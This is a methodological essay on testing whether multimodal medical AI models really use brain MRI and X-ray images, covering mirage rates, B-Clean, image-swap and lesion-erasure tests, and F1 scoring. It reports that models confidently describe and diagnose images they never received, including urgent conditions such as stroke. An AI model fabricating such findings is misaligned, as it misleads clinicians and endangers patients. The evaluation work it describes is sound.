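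Removing the findings from a case can leave very little text. Suh, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Diagnostic Reasoning of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 401 cases from the figures in a radiology journal and deleted the findings and diagnoses from the captions. In 124 cases, no medical history remained. The models, tested in 2024, included the right diagnosis among three suggestions in 36% to 61% of cases with a history and 2% to 25% of cases without one. The two groups contained different cases, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

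Systems in this field often include written findings in the prompt without calling them that. In Chen and colleagues' system, for example, software measures the hippocampus and writes "significant atrophy" in the prompt, which is part of a radiologist's job. This can be a sensible design, but a test of whether the model can read the image should leave out both the description of atrophy and the list of regional volumes.

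### What models do when the image is missing

An evaluator can measure how much of a test can be answered from the text alone by asking the same questions without the images. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford did this with leading commercial models in *Mirage*. They call it a "mirage" when a model describes, without any sign of doubt, an image it never received.

The researchers first wrote 200 questions about images of 20 types, from chest X-rays to car number plates, but attached no images. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate was the percentage of answers that did neither. All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60%.

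Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence made the problem worse, raising most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. The models detected the missing image more often on the ordinary chat websites, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers wrote in the prompt that there was an attachment.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe a brain MRI and give a final diagnosis, again without an image. "Normal" was one of the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it. The same was true for chest X-rays, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs, and some of the diagnoses would have required urgent treatment. In a separate example, Gemini described a bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed an acute stroke.

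The prompt for these diagnoses included the false statement that one image was attached, which probably made invented answers more likely. But a hospital's software could easily send the same kind of prompt after a scan failed to upload. The clinician would then receive a confident report with no sign that the scan was missing.

Other models may fail in the opposite direction. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI images, a small MedGemma model nearly always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no image, so it scored very well on normal cases and very badly on abnormal ones. Evaluators should therefore report no-image results separately for people with and without the disorder, because the average can hide the fact that a model gives the same answer almost every time.

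### Calculating the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six well-known sets of questions about images or videos, three of them medical. They ran each test with and without the visual material and kept the prompt the same. The mirage score is

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions about microscope images correctly without seeing the images, an accuracy of 43.8%. With the images, it scored 61.5%. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, was therefore about 71%.

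On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The averages for individual question sets ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical sets towards the top. For every model on every question set, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added.

These figures include lucky guesses, which matter a lot when there are only two possible diagnoses. Suppose half the people in a test have depression. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly with the scan and guessed at random without it would have a mirage score of 50%. If its accuracy with the scan were only 60%, its mirage score would be 83%, even though all its accuracy above chance came from the scan.

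Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects for this. If every microscope question had five options, chance would be 20%, and GPT-5.1's corrected score would be (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%. For a two-way diagnosis, the evaluator should publish both accuracies alongside any ratio.

A high mirage score shows that a model can pass much of the test without the images, but it does not prove that the model ignores an image when it has one. A person might guess the answer from a question's wording and still look at the picture to confirm it. Asadi and colleagues make a similar point and do not claim that models never use images.

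### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To find out how much the wording alone could reveal, the Stanford team trained a small text-only Qwen model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray dataset, with all the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. On a private test set, it outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the correct ones supplied with the questions.

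The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. During the training, it probably learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote the questions and answer options. The radiologists had no comparable training on those patterns, so the result is not evidence that the small model knows more about X-rays. The result does show that keeping the test answers secret is not enough if the training questions follow the same patterns.

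The wording of the prompt also affects the result. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 three of the question sets again, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. In one set covering 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher in 23 subjects when the prompt let it assume there was an image, lower in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it could see an image draws on patterns that it does not use when openly guessing. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The prompt for open guessing also asked the model to give its reasons, which could have affected its answers. In either case, a test that relies only on open guessing can underestimate how many questions can be answered without the image.

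### Removing questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing set of questions:

1. Run every model on all the questions without the images, using prompts that do not mention that the images are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set. Remove the questions that this model answers correctly as well.
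4. Run the original models on the remaining questions with the images.

Without images, GPT-5.1 got 456 of the 1,042 microscope questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 468 and Gemini 3 Pro got 335. Removing every question that any of the three got right left 240. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Removing such questions changed the ranking of the models on two of the three question sets that the researchers cleaned.

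The cleaned scores are hard to interpret on their own. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right by luck on 49% of them, and B-Clean would remove those questions. On the questions that remain, a model whose answer doesn't change when it sees the image will repeat its mistake, so its score can fall below chance. Asadi and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing the models included in the procedure, but should not be treated as absolute measures or compared with other models' scores.

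B-Clean works poorly for a two-way diagnosis. If three models guessed independently, it would remove 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the cases by luck alone. Using just one good text-only model would leave a very unusual group of patients. Vu and Balloccu's best model misclassified 234 of 1,772 people from their records, and B-Clean would keep only those 234, who are depressed people whose records look healthy and healthy people whose records suggest depression. This group is valuable for testing whether the scan adds anything, but it cannot show how the system would perform in a clinic.

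B-Clean also cannot detect clues in the image itself. A model that answers by recognising the scanner or remembering a public scan from training will do badly without the image, so the question will remain in the test. Another text-only model might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions.

It is usually better to keep all the patients and report the difficult group separately. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* takes this approach. When every X-ray in a group showed the finding named in the question, a text-only model scored 91.8%, mostly by answering "yes". On the questions that required the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for the best vision-language model.

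### A brain MRI test that was hard even with the scan

Another approach is to remove the clues while creating the questions. Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) did this in *NeuroQA* for 56,953 questions about brain MRI scans from 12,977 people. The team included two of the *Mirage* researchers.

Rebalancing one benchmark's questions and deleting the names of the data sets from them cut accuracy without images from over 80% to 44.6%, close to the 39.5% expected from guessing. The rebalancing removed question templates that had the same answer more than 95% of the time, reduced the number of questions from other unbalanced templates, and made "yes" and "no" equally common for each template within each data set.

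The remaining questions were very difficult. On the public test set, giving the most common answer for each template scored 49.4%. The best vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5% with the scans, and a conventional image model trained for the task scored 43.7%. Two doctors, residents in radiology and neurosurgery, averaged 48.9% on the questions with fixed answer options in a sample of 100.

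The doctors' result makes a model's low score harder to interpret. Some of the correct answers came from software measurements or clinical tests, and a person could not reliably determine them by looking at the scan. A model might therefore score low because it reads scans badly or because the scan does not clearly show the answer. To tell which, a test also needs cases with an abnormality that radiologists can reliably identify on the scan. If the model fails on those too, its difficulty is with reading images.

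### A specification for a private test set

Asadi and colleagues call for private or regularly updated tests, because public ones eventually end up in training data. NeuroQA keeps the answers to 5,581 questions private and places each person in only one part of the data. However, its scans come from existing research collections that developers may also have used for training. A test for clinical use should therefore use newly collected scans and meet these requirements:

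1. Use several hospitals, including at least two that supplied no data for training or fine-tuning the model. With only one new hospital, it would be hard to tell a general drop in accuracy from a local problem.
2. Include consecutive patients for whom doctors faced the decision described in the intended-use statement. Each hospital should supply patients from both diagnostic groups, and the evaluator should define a smaller age-matched group in advance.
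3. Divide the data by patient. All of a person's slices, repeat scans and measurements must stay together. The team may use a development set to choose the prompt, any example patients and the threshold for a diagnosis, but must not use the final test set for these choices.
4. Limit each record to what the doctor knew when requesting the scan. Remove hospital names and descriptions of imaging findings. If the finished product will use regional volumes, store them separately so that the evaluator can also test the model without them.
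5. Keep the scans and diagnoses on a computer that the developer cannot access. The developer submits a fixed version of the model and receives the results. Limit the number of attempts, because repeated feedback would allow the developer to adjust the model to the test. If a closed model requires sending scans to a company, the contract should prohibit the company from keeping them or using them for training.
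6. Publish the accuracy of simple alternatives alongside the model's accuracy. These should include always giving the more common diagnosis, a classifier using only age, sex, site and scanner, and a text-only model trained on the records.
7. Include a separate set of scans with clear abnormalities, and have radiologists read them under the same conditions as the model.
8. Report the number of correct and incorrect diagnoses for each hospital, scanner manufacturer, age group, sex and level of severity. Do the same for patients whom the text-only model misclassified. Choose these subgroups before running the test. If a model is 90% accurate for 900 patients scanned on one manufacturer's machines and 60% accurate for 100 scanned on another's, its overall accuracy is still 87%.

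## Separating the effect of the scan from the effect of mentioning it

Even a well-built test set cannot show why a model's score rises when its developer adds a scan, because several things change at once. The prompt now mentions MRI data, the input includes an image, and that image may contain information about the patient's brain. Only that information would justify scanning a patient, so an evaluation has to measure its effect separately.

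To separate the two effects, the evaluator changes one part of the input, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's answers for the same patients. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two runs must come from the part that changed.

### Five versions of the same prompt

Vu and Balloccu did this with 12 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,772 people from FOR2107 and 1,336 from OASIS-3, of whom 487 were in cognitive decline and 849 were cognitively normal. Each model classified every person five times, with these inputs:

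1. The clinical record alone, which is the text-only condition.
2. The record and a scan mention. The prompt adds the words "and their MRI data (brain parcellation volume, visualization of brain regions)" but supplies no such data.
3. The record, the mention and a plot of three slices through the patient's brain.
4. The record, the mention, the plot and the regional volumes written out as text.
5. The same as version 4, with an unrelated image in place of the plot. This image was either a photograph of a dog or a stylised science-fiction brain.

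The table gives F1 scores on FOR2107 for four of the models.

| Inputs | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.546 | 0.828 |
| Record and scan mention | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.280 | 0.844 |
| Record, mention and plot | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.447 | 0.846 |
| Record, mention, plot and volumes | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.347 | 0.845 |
| Record, mention, unrelated image and volumes | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.365 | 0.848 |

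As the earlier counts showed, Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled nearly everyone a control when it had only the record. Its F1 was well below the 0.40 expected from randomly labelling 40% of people depressed, the true share in the cohort. Mentioning a scan raised F1 to 0.728, although the model received no scan. The model also classified more people correctly, with accuracy rising from 63.7% to 81.6%.

The added words are the same for everyone, so they contain no information about any individual, and the improvement must come from a change in how the model uses the record. The mention raised the model's probability of depression for both controls and patients, which fits a shift in the model's boundary between the two labels.

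A developer who compared only the record with the full set of inputs would have found a gain of 0.570 and might have credited the scan with it. The intermediate condition splits that gain into two parts:

F1(full) − F1(record) = [F1(mention) − F1(record)] + [F1(full) − F1(mention)]

0.570 = 0.575 − 0.005

The approximate 95% interval for the effect of the mention is 0.531 to 0.620. The interval for adding the plot and volumes is −0.039 to +0.030, so the true effect on F1 may be zero. Replacing the plot with an unrelated image changed F1 by +0.005, with an interval of −0.024 to +0.035.

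Ministral-3-3B, a small model from Mistral, gained 0.416 from the mention of a scan and another 0.197 from the plot and volumes together. Replacing the plot with an unrelated image lowered its score by only 0.002, so the second gain hardly depended on the plot showing the patient's own brain, though it may have depended on the volumes.

An evaluator who looks only at F1 can miss large changes in a model's answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B already had the mention and the plot, adding the volumes raised its recall from 55.5% to 84.5% and lowered its precision from 87.8% to 63.2%. F1 rose slightly, but accuracy fell from 79.3% to 74.4%.

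### Testing the wording

Mentioning the scan makes the prompt longer and changes its wording, and either change alone might have shifted the answers. Vu and Balloccu therefore tried two other additions to the prompt without supplying any scan. One falsely stated that functional MRI data were available, and the other was about the weather.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FOR2107 | Ministral-3-3B, FOR2107 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OASIS-3 | Ministral-3-3B, OASIS-3 |
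|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 0.504 |
| MRI mention | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
| False functional MRI mention | 0.702 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Weather sentence | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.425 |

The false functional MRI claim was almost as effective as the original mention for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on depression. The weather sentence lowered F1 for both models in both cohorts, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers tested two more models, InternVL3.5-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B, the functional MRI claim again gave a higher F1 than the weather sentence in both cohorts. The size of the effect varied widely, and on OASIS-3 the functional MRI claim gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B only about a third of the gain from the original mention.

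The researchers then tried 27 phrases on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 15 people with depression from FOR2107. For each phrase they measured how far the average probability of depression moved from its level with the record alone. They also looked inside the model, at the list of numbers it holds just before it begins to settle on a label. Averaging the change in these numbers when the original mention is added gives a direction:

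d = (1/N) × Σ [h(record and mention) − h(record)]

Here h is the list of numbers for one patient, and the sum runs over all N patients. Cosine similarity shows whether another phrase shifts the model in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite.

The phrase "fMRI data is included" came closest to reproducing the original effect, but mentioning brain imaging was neither sufficient nor necessary for it. "Brain scans have been performed" lowered the probability of depression by 0.01, and "Brain MRI findings are available" raised it by only 0.02, while the neutral phrase "Data is provided below" raised it noticeably. Telling the model that it was an expert psychiatrist lowered the probability by 0.07. Vu and Balloccu conclude that the shift was most strongly associated with announcements that a result is available.

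This small exploratory test included no healthy controls, so it cannot show whether a phrase helps the model tell depressed people from healthy ones or just makes "depressed" a more likely answer for everyone. The researchers also say that the direction inside the model is only correlated with the changed diagnoses. To show that it causes them, they would have to alter the direction itself and check whether the diagnoses change.

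### Larger models, medical models and cognitive decline

Mentioning a scan in the prompt raised F1 for ten of the 12 models and lowered it for two. The largest gains came from models that did very badly with the record alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model, stayed between 0.828 and 0.848 in all five conditions on FOR2107. But size does not fully explain the differences. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model, lost 0.266 when the prompt mentioned a scan, while two models with 32 billion parameters gained 0.071 and 0.079.

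On OASIS-3, mentioning the scan raised F1 for six models and lowered it for the other six. The real plot helped more often there, as these four models show.

| Inputs, OASIS-3 | InternVL3.5-14B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.773 | 0.359 | 0.539 | 0.786 |
| Record and scan mention | 0.584 | 0.465 | 0.534 | 0.778 |
| Record, mention and plot | 0.731 | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.776 |
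| Record, mention, plot and volumes | 0.738 | 0.659 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| Record, mention, unrelated image and volumes | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.778 |

Adding the plot to a prompt that mentioned the scan raised F1 for seven of the 12 models, four of them by more than 0.14. Mentioning the scan without the plot lowered InternVL3.5-14B's F1 by 0.189, and adding the plot restored most of the loss. When the prompt mentioned the scan but didn't include the plot, Qwen2.5-VL-32B labelled everyone as being in cognitive decline and was 36.5% accurate. With the plot, its accuracy was 74.7%.

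These gains are the study's best evidence that the image matters, and they are plausible because structural MRI shows much more about dementia than about depression. But the researchers never gave the models an unrelated image without the regional volumes, so they didn't directly test whether the gains depended on what the plot showed. When the volumes were included, replacing the plot with an unrelated image made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score and improved GLM-4.6V-Flash's. It lowered InternVL3.5-14B's score by 0.055 and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 0.060. These two drops could be a sign that the models were using the plot, but the researchers report no intervals for them.

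The two medically tuned MedGemma models responded differently again. On FOR2107, mentioning the scan raised the larger model's F1 from 0.467 to 0.582, and the plot raised it to 0.625. Adding the volumes then lowered it to 0.386. The smaller model found almost no depressed patients in any condition.

On OASIS-3, both MedGemma models gave the same output with and without the mention. Adding the plot then raised the larger model's F1 from 0.071 to 0.606 and lowered the smaller model's from 0.739 to 0.413. Vu and Balloccu infer that these models were more sensitive to the image than to the wording. But identical output from two models for 1,336 people is unusual, and an evaluator who saw it should first confirm that the changed prompt had reached the model.

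"Modality collapse" is when a model with one kind of input does about as well as a model with several, which suggests that the extra input contributes little. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fits this description on both cohorts. Adding inputs changed the small models' scores a great deal, but most of the change came from words about the scan. Similar accuracy does not prove that a model ignores the extra input, and the same caveat applies to Asadi and colleagues' mirage score.

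Vu and Balloccu made stronger claims in the first version of *The Scaffold Effect*. In the latest version, they call the result a "modality-collapse-like pattern" and say that the comparison with an unrelated image does not establish that all the gains on OASIS-3 came from the prompt's wording. The later description is the better one to cite because it matches the mixed results.

### What the unrelated image cannot show

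The image swap in this study replaced the plot but left the patient's true regional volumes in the prompt. Software calculates those volumes from the scan, so the model still had information from the patient's own brain. An unchanged score shows that the plot added little beyond the volumes, not that the scan as a whole was irrelevant.

The choice of replacement image is also a problem, because a model might recognise that a photograph of a dog is irrelevant and answer from the record, yet still be influenced by a real brain scan. The stylised brain might affect the model differently from the dog, but readers cannot check this because the published results for the two images are combined.

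Replacing a scan with an obviously wrong image can give misleading results about whether a model uses the scan. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, researchers asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Google's Gemma-4-26B declined to answer most questions when shown the cat, usually on the grounds that there was no chest. Whenever it and two other models did answer, they said "no", so their accuracy depended on how often "no" was correct. Yet the same three models changed about half of their correct answers when given a real X-ray with the opposite label, which shows that they were using the images.

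Even a plain grey image can raise a model's score. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 34.5% of 400 medical questions correctly without an image, 43.5% with a uniform grey image and 56.5% with the real one. Comparing only the real image with no image would attribute the full 22-point gain to the image's content, although the grey image alone adds 9 points. Blank and missing images are therefore separate test conditions.

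Structural MRI reveals little about depression, so even a model that used the scan perfectly would change few of its diagnoses on FOR2107. This makes the cohort useful for detecting whether a model responds to the mention of a scan, which should have no effect. It is a poor test of whether a model can read a scan; OASIS-3 is better for that.

### Swapping in another patient's scan

A stronger test keeps the record and wording fixed and replaces the patient's scan with a real scan from someone else. The test requires two replacement scans for each patient, one from a person with the same diagnosis and one from a person with the opposite diagnosis. For the 41-year-old woman with depression, these would be the scans of another depressed woman and a healthy woman, both about her age and scanned on the same type of machine.

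Let q be the probability that the model gives to the patient's recorded diagnosis. If a closed model does not provide probabilities, q can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evaluator calculates four differences for each patient and averages them over all patients:

mention effect = q(mention) − q(record only)

presence effect = ½ × [q(same-diagnosis scan) + q(opposite-diagnosis scan)] − q(mention)

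content effect = q(same-diagnosis scan) − q(opposite-diagnosis scan)

own-scan effect = q(own scan) − q(same-diagnosis scan)

The presence effect is the change from supplying a brain scan whose diagnosis is equally likely to match the patient's or not. The content effect shows how much the answer depends on features that differ between the two diagnostic groups. The own-scan effect covers anything specific to the individual, such as the severity of atrophy. Together they account for the whole difference between the complete system and the record alone:

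q(own scan) − q(record only) = mention effect + presence effect + ½ × content effect + own-scan effect

Suppose the average probability of the correct diagnosis is 0.60 with the record alone, 0.70 when a scan is only mentioned, 0.75 with a same-diagnosis scan, 0.71 with an opposite-diagnosis scan and 0.75 with the patient's own scan. The complete system gains 0.15, of which 0.10 comes from the mention, 0.03 from the presence of a scan and 0.02 from the scan's content. A developer could truthfully report the full gain, but most of it would be available without scanning anyone.

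The evaluator has to replace everything that comes from the scan, including the plot, the volumes and any descriptions such as "significant atrophy". If only the picture changes, the model receives information from two different brains. Testing the picture and the measurements separately is still useful, as long as the evaluator also tests changing both together.

The replacement scans should match the patient's age, sex, hospital and scanner. Otherwise, a difference between the results for same-diagnosis and opposite-diagnosis scans could come from one of these factors rather than the diagnosis. Using several replacement scans per patient is also safer, because a single one may be unusual.

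### Flip rates and paired analysis

The chest X-ray study used this same-label and opposite-label design on eight open-weight systems, without clinical records. For the answers that were correct with the original X-ray, the researchers calculated the flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed, under each swap. They then subtracted one from the other:

specificity premium = flip rate with opposite-label image − flip rate with same-label image

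A system scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it changes its answers at random whenever it receives a new image.

| System | Flip rate, same label | Flip rate, opposite label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

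LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about equally often whether the new X-ray had the same label or the opposite one. Without the same-label swap, its 15% flip rate might have passed for modest use of the image. (Gemma's premium differs slightly from the difference between its two rates because a few unanswered questions drop out of the comparison.)

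The replacement X-rays matched the originals only on the finding in question. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three images had the same view, the premium for the systems that used the image fell from 22.7–41.8 to 16.1–33.5. The upper figure in each range belongs to a conventional image classifier included for reference. All the systems stayed in the same categories, but the drop shows why replacement images should be closely matched.

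In this chest X-ray task, replacing the image with an opposite-label one reverses the correct answer, so an ideal system would have a flip rate of 100%. A 100% flip rate is not the goal when the prompt also contains a clinical record, because the record still supports the original diagnosis. The answer should then change only as much as the scan's reliability justifies.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much that is. The hippocampal measure given earlier has 73% sensitivity and 71% specificity, so a positive result multiplies the odds of the disorder by 0.73 / 0.29, or about 2.5, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.27 / 0.71, or about 0.38. If the record alone makes the disorder 80% likely, a positive scan raises this to 91% and a negative scan lowers it to 60%. Both results lead to the same diagnosis, even though the probabilities differ by 31 points. If the record leaves the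 probability at 50%, a positive scan raises it to 72% and a negative scan lowers it to 28%, so the diagnosis depends on the scan result.

This calculation assumes that, among people with the same diagnosis, the scan and record are unrelated. In practice they share some information, so the change should usually be smaller. The calculation still shows why the evaluator should report changes in probability as well as flip rates, and give separate results for patients whose records don't settle the diagnosis.

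The analysis should also be paired, meaning that it compares each patient's answers with the same patient's answers in another condition. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for 1,000 patients with their own scans and 82% accurate with opposite-diagnosis scans. McNemar's test uses only the patients whose result changed. With b patients right only with their own scan and c right only with the other scan,

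z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If 30 patients went from right to wrong and none went the other way, z is 5.5, which is very strong evidence of an effect. If 130 went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, z is 1.98, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The overall accuracies are the same in both cases, but the swap changed 230 patients' results in the second case rather than 30.

Vu and Balloccu estimated their intervals from the overall scores in each condition, so the intervals do not account for which patients' answers changed between conditions. Publishing each patient's answers would allow a paired analysis. When a patient contributes several scans, the evaluator should also calculate intervals by resampling whole patients, as the chest X-ray researchers did.

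### Interpreting the possible results

No single comparison is enough to decide whether a model uses the scan. The table shows how to read the main patterns.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The mention alone changes diagnoses | The wording affects the answer, so every other comparison must keep it fixed |
| Any brain scan changes diagnoses, with no difference between same-diagnosis and opposite-diagnosis scans | The model responds to having a scan, but not to anything in it that separates the two groups |
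| The patient's own scan and both replacements give the same answers | The content of the scan does not affect the diagnosis |
| An opposite-diagnosis scan lowers the probability of the recorded diagnosis more than a same-diagnosis scan does | The model uses something that differs between the groups, which may be the disorder or a remaining shortcut |
| The patient's own scan does better than a same-diagnosis scan | The model uses details specific to this person, or it has seen the scan in training |

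If the scan's content has no effect on the diagnosis, the evaluator should repeat the swap on the separate set of scans with clear abnormalities. A model that changes its answer about a tumour but not about depression may be behaving correctly, although the scan adds nothing to its diagnosis of depression.

Abbasi and colleagues propose a different set of checks for their brain MRI questions. Accuracy must fall towards chance without the image, the model must not describe missing images, and its statements about a scan must rarely contradict software measurements. The accuracy requirement would not work for a system that also reads the patient's record, because the information in the record should keep accuracy well above chance without the scan. The checks also do not replace the patient's scan with another person's, so they cannot separate the effect of having an image from the effect of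 its content.

### Evidence from other image swaps

Vision-language models can use brain scans when the task depends on the scans and training has prepared the models for it. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (Patel and Liu, 2026) describes BrainDiff, a model that compares a patient's earlier and current scans and reports what has changed. Patel and Liu tested it on 955 pairs of scans in which the radiologist had reported either worsening or improvement, but not both. With the scans in the right order, BrainDiff's reports separated worsening from improvement with an AUC of 0.714.

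The researchers then swapped the two scans but kept the earlier written report the same. The AUC fell by 0.305 to 0.409, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The model now tended to report the opposite direction of change, as it should if it was comparing the images. A complete reversal would have given 0.286, so other parts of the input probably still influenced its answers. Without the researchers' special training, the model's AUC fell by only 0.163, which suggests that such training can increase how much a model depends on the scans.

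Results for general medical questions are weaker. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* replaced each image with a very similar one that had a different recorded answer. This reduced the accuracy of four small models by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general questions. However, the original answer may still have been correct for some medical replacements, because different images in these collections can come with different questions. A swap is easiest to interpret when someone has checked the answer to the same question for both images.

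*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test that replaced the original image with a manually reviewed one that matched a wrong answer option. A model that used the image should have switched to that option, but performance fell sharply for every model tested.

An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically trained model changed 39.8% of its answers when the researchers shuffled the images, and concludes that the model ignored the image content in the other 60.2%. That conclusion is too strong, because some of those answers could have stayed the same for other reasons. For example, the model might have detected a fracture in the real image and guessed "fracture" when the image was unreadable.

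Evaluators can also test whether a model detects that the image and the text do not belong together. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, detected 35.0% of such mismatches, and OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Both models are now old. Detecting a mismatch is also a separate skill from using the scan, since the wrong patient's scan might influence a model's answer even if the model doesn't mention the mismatch.

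### Erasing the lesion instead of replacing the scan

Replacing a whole scan changes everything in it, including skull shape and image quality. For disorders with a visible lesion, a more precise test removes only the lesion. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to brain MRI and four other kinds of medical image. Software filled in the area of the lesion to look like normal tissue. In a control image, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

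The researchers measured the difference between the two edits:

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion − share of control images on which it denies the lesion

Both "absent" and a referral to a doctor counted as denying the lesion. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that says "absent" whenever it detects editing.

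The nine commercial models in the test included current systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with lesions but still reported the lesion on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images where it had been erased. Their evidence sensitivity gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the models reported a lesion, so the question alone did not produce the false reports.

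A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 images they accepted as free of it, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so traces left by imperfect erasure explain only part of the result.

A developer can also train a model to pass this kind of test. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on erased and control images, which raised its evidence sensitivity gap to 0.758, far above that of every commercial model. They then tested it on unedited pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without. Its gap was 0.243, the same as before training and well below Gemini 4 Argon's 0.466. If a developer has trained a model on edited or swapped images, the evaluator should also test it on unedited scans that differ in the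 finding.

Erasing the lesion works as a test for tumours, but depression has no lesion, and the atrophy of Alzheimer's disease is spread through the brain. For those disorders, swapping in closely matched scans from other patients remains more practical.

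## Scoring: thresholds, false positives, calibration and sample size

Running a model on the same patients with and without the scan, or with someone else's scan, produces a list of labels and probabilities for each test condition. The score determines what comparing these lists can show. Two test conditions can have nearly the same F1 but very different consequences for patients.

### Equal F1 scores, very different errors

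Vu and Balloccu report precision and recall for every condition, so we can work out the counts from the group sizes. Multiplying recall by 701, the number of depressed people, gives the number the model correctly labelled depressed. Dividing that by precision gives the total number it labelled depressed. The table shows these counts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on FOR2107, accurate to within one or two people.

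| Inputs | Depressed, found | Depressed, missed | Controls labelled depressed | Controls labelled control | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 58 | 643 | 0 | 1,071 | 0.153 |
| Record and scan mention | 437 | 264 | 62 | 1,009 | 0.728 |
| Record, mention, plot and volumes | 592 | 109 | 345 | 726 | 0.723 |
| Record, mention, unrelated image and volumes | 563 | 138 | 282 | 789 | 0.728 |

Adding the plot and volumes to the mention left F1 almost unchanged. But false positives rose from 62 to 345, more than fivefold, while the model found 155 more of the depressed people. The formula for F1 explains why these changes cancel out. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for missed cases,

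F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Extra positive labels raise F1 as long as more than F1/2 of them are correct. At an F1 of 0.728, more than 36% must be correct, and 35% of the net increase in positive labels was. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. That threshold therefore never exceeds 0.5, however much harm a false positive does.

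The confidence interval for this change in F1 includes zero, so it doesn't help. But specificity fell from 94.2% to 67.8%, and the confidence interval on that drop is only about plus or minus three points, even treating the two runs as independent.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error, which F1 does not take into account. Finding 155 more cases added 283 false positives, so the exchange was worthwhile if missing a depressed person does more than about 1.8 times the harm of wrongly labelling a healthy one. In a clinic where depression is rarer than in this cohort, each extra case found would come with more false positives.

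The result even depends on which group the evaluator calls positive. If "control" is the positive label, the F1 scores for the first three rows become 0.77, 0.86 and 0.76. The mention alone clearly scores highest, and the full set of inputs scores no better than the record.

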